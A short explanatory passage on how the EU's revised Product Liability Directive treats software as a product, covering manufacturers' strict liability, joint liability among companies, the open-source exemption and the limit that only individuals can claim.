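The European Union places more of the liability on the developer. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for damage from defects without requiring proof of carelessness. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and that company can seek contributions from the others. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. Only individuals can claim, mainly for injury, damaged property and lost personal data, so a public agency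 or an archive could not use the directive to recover its clean-up costs.
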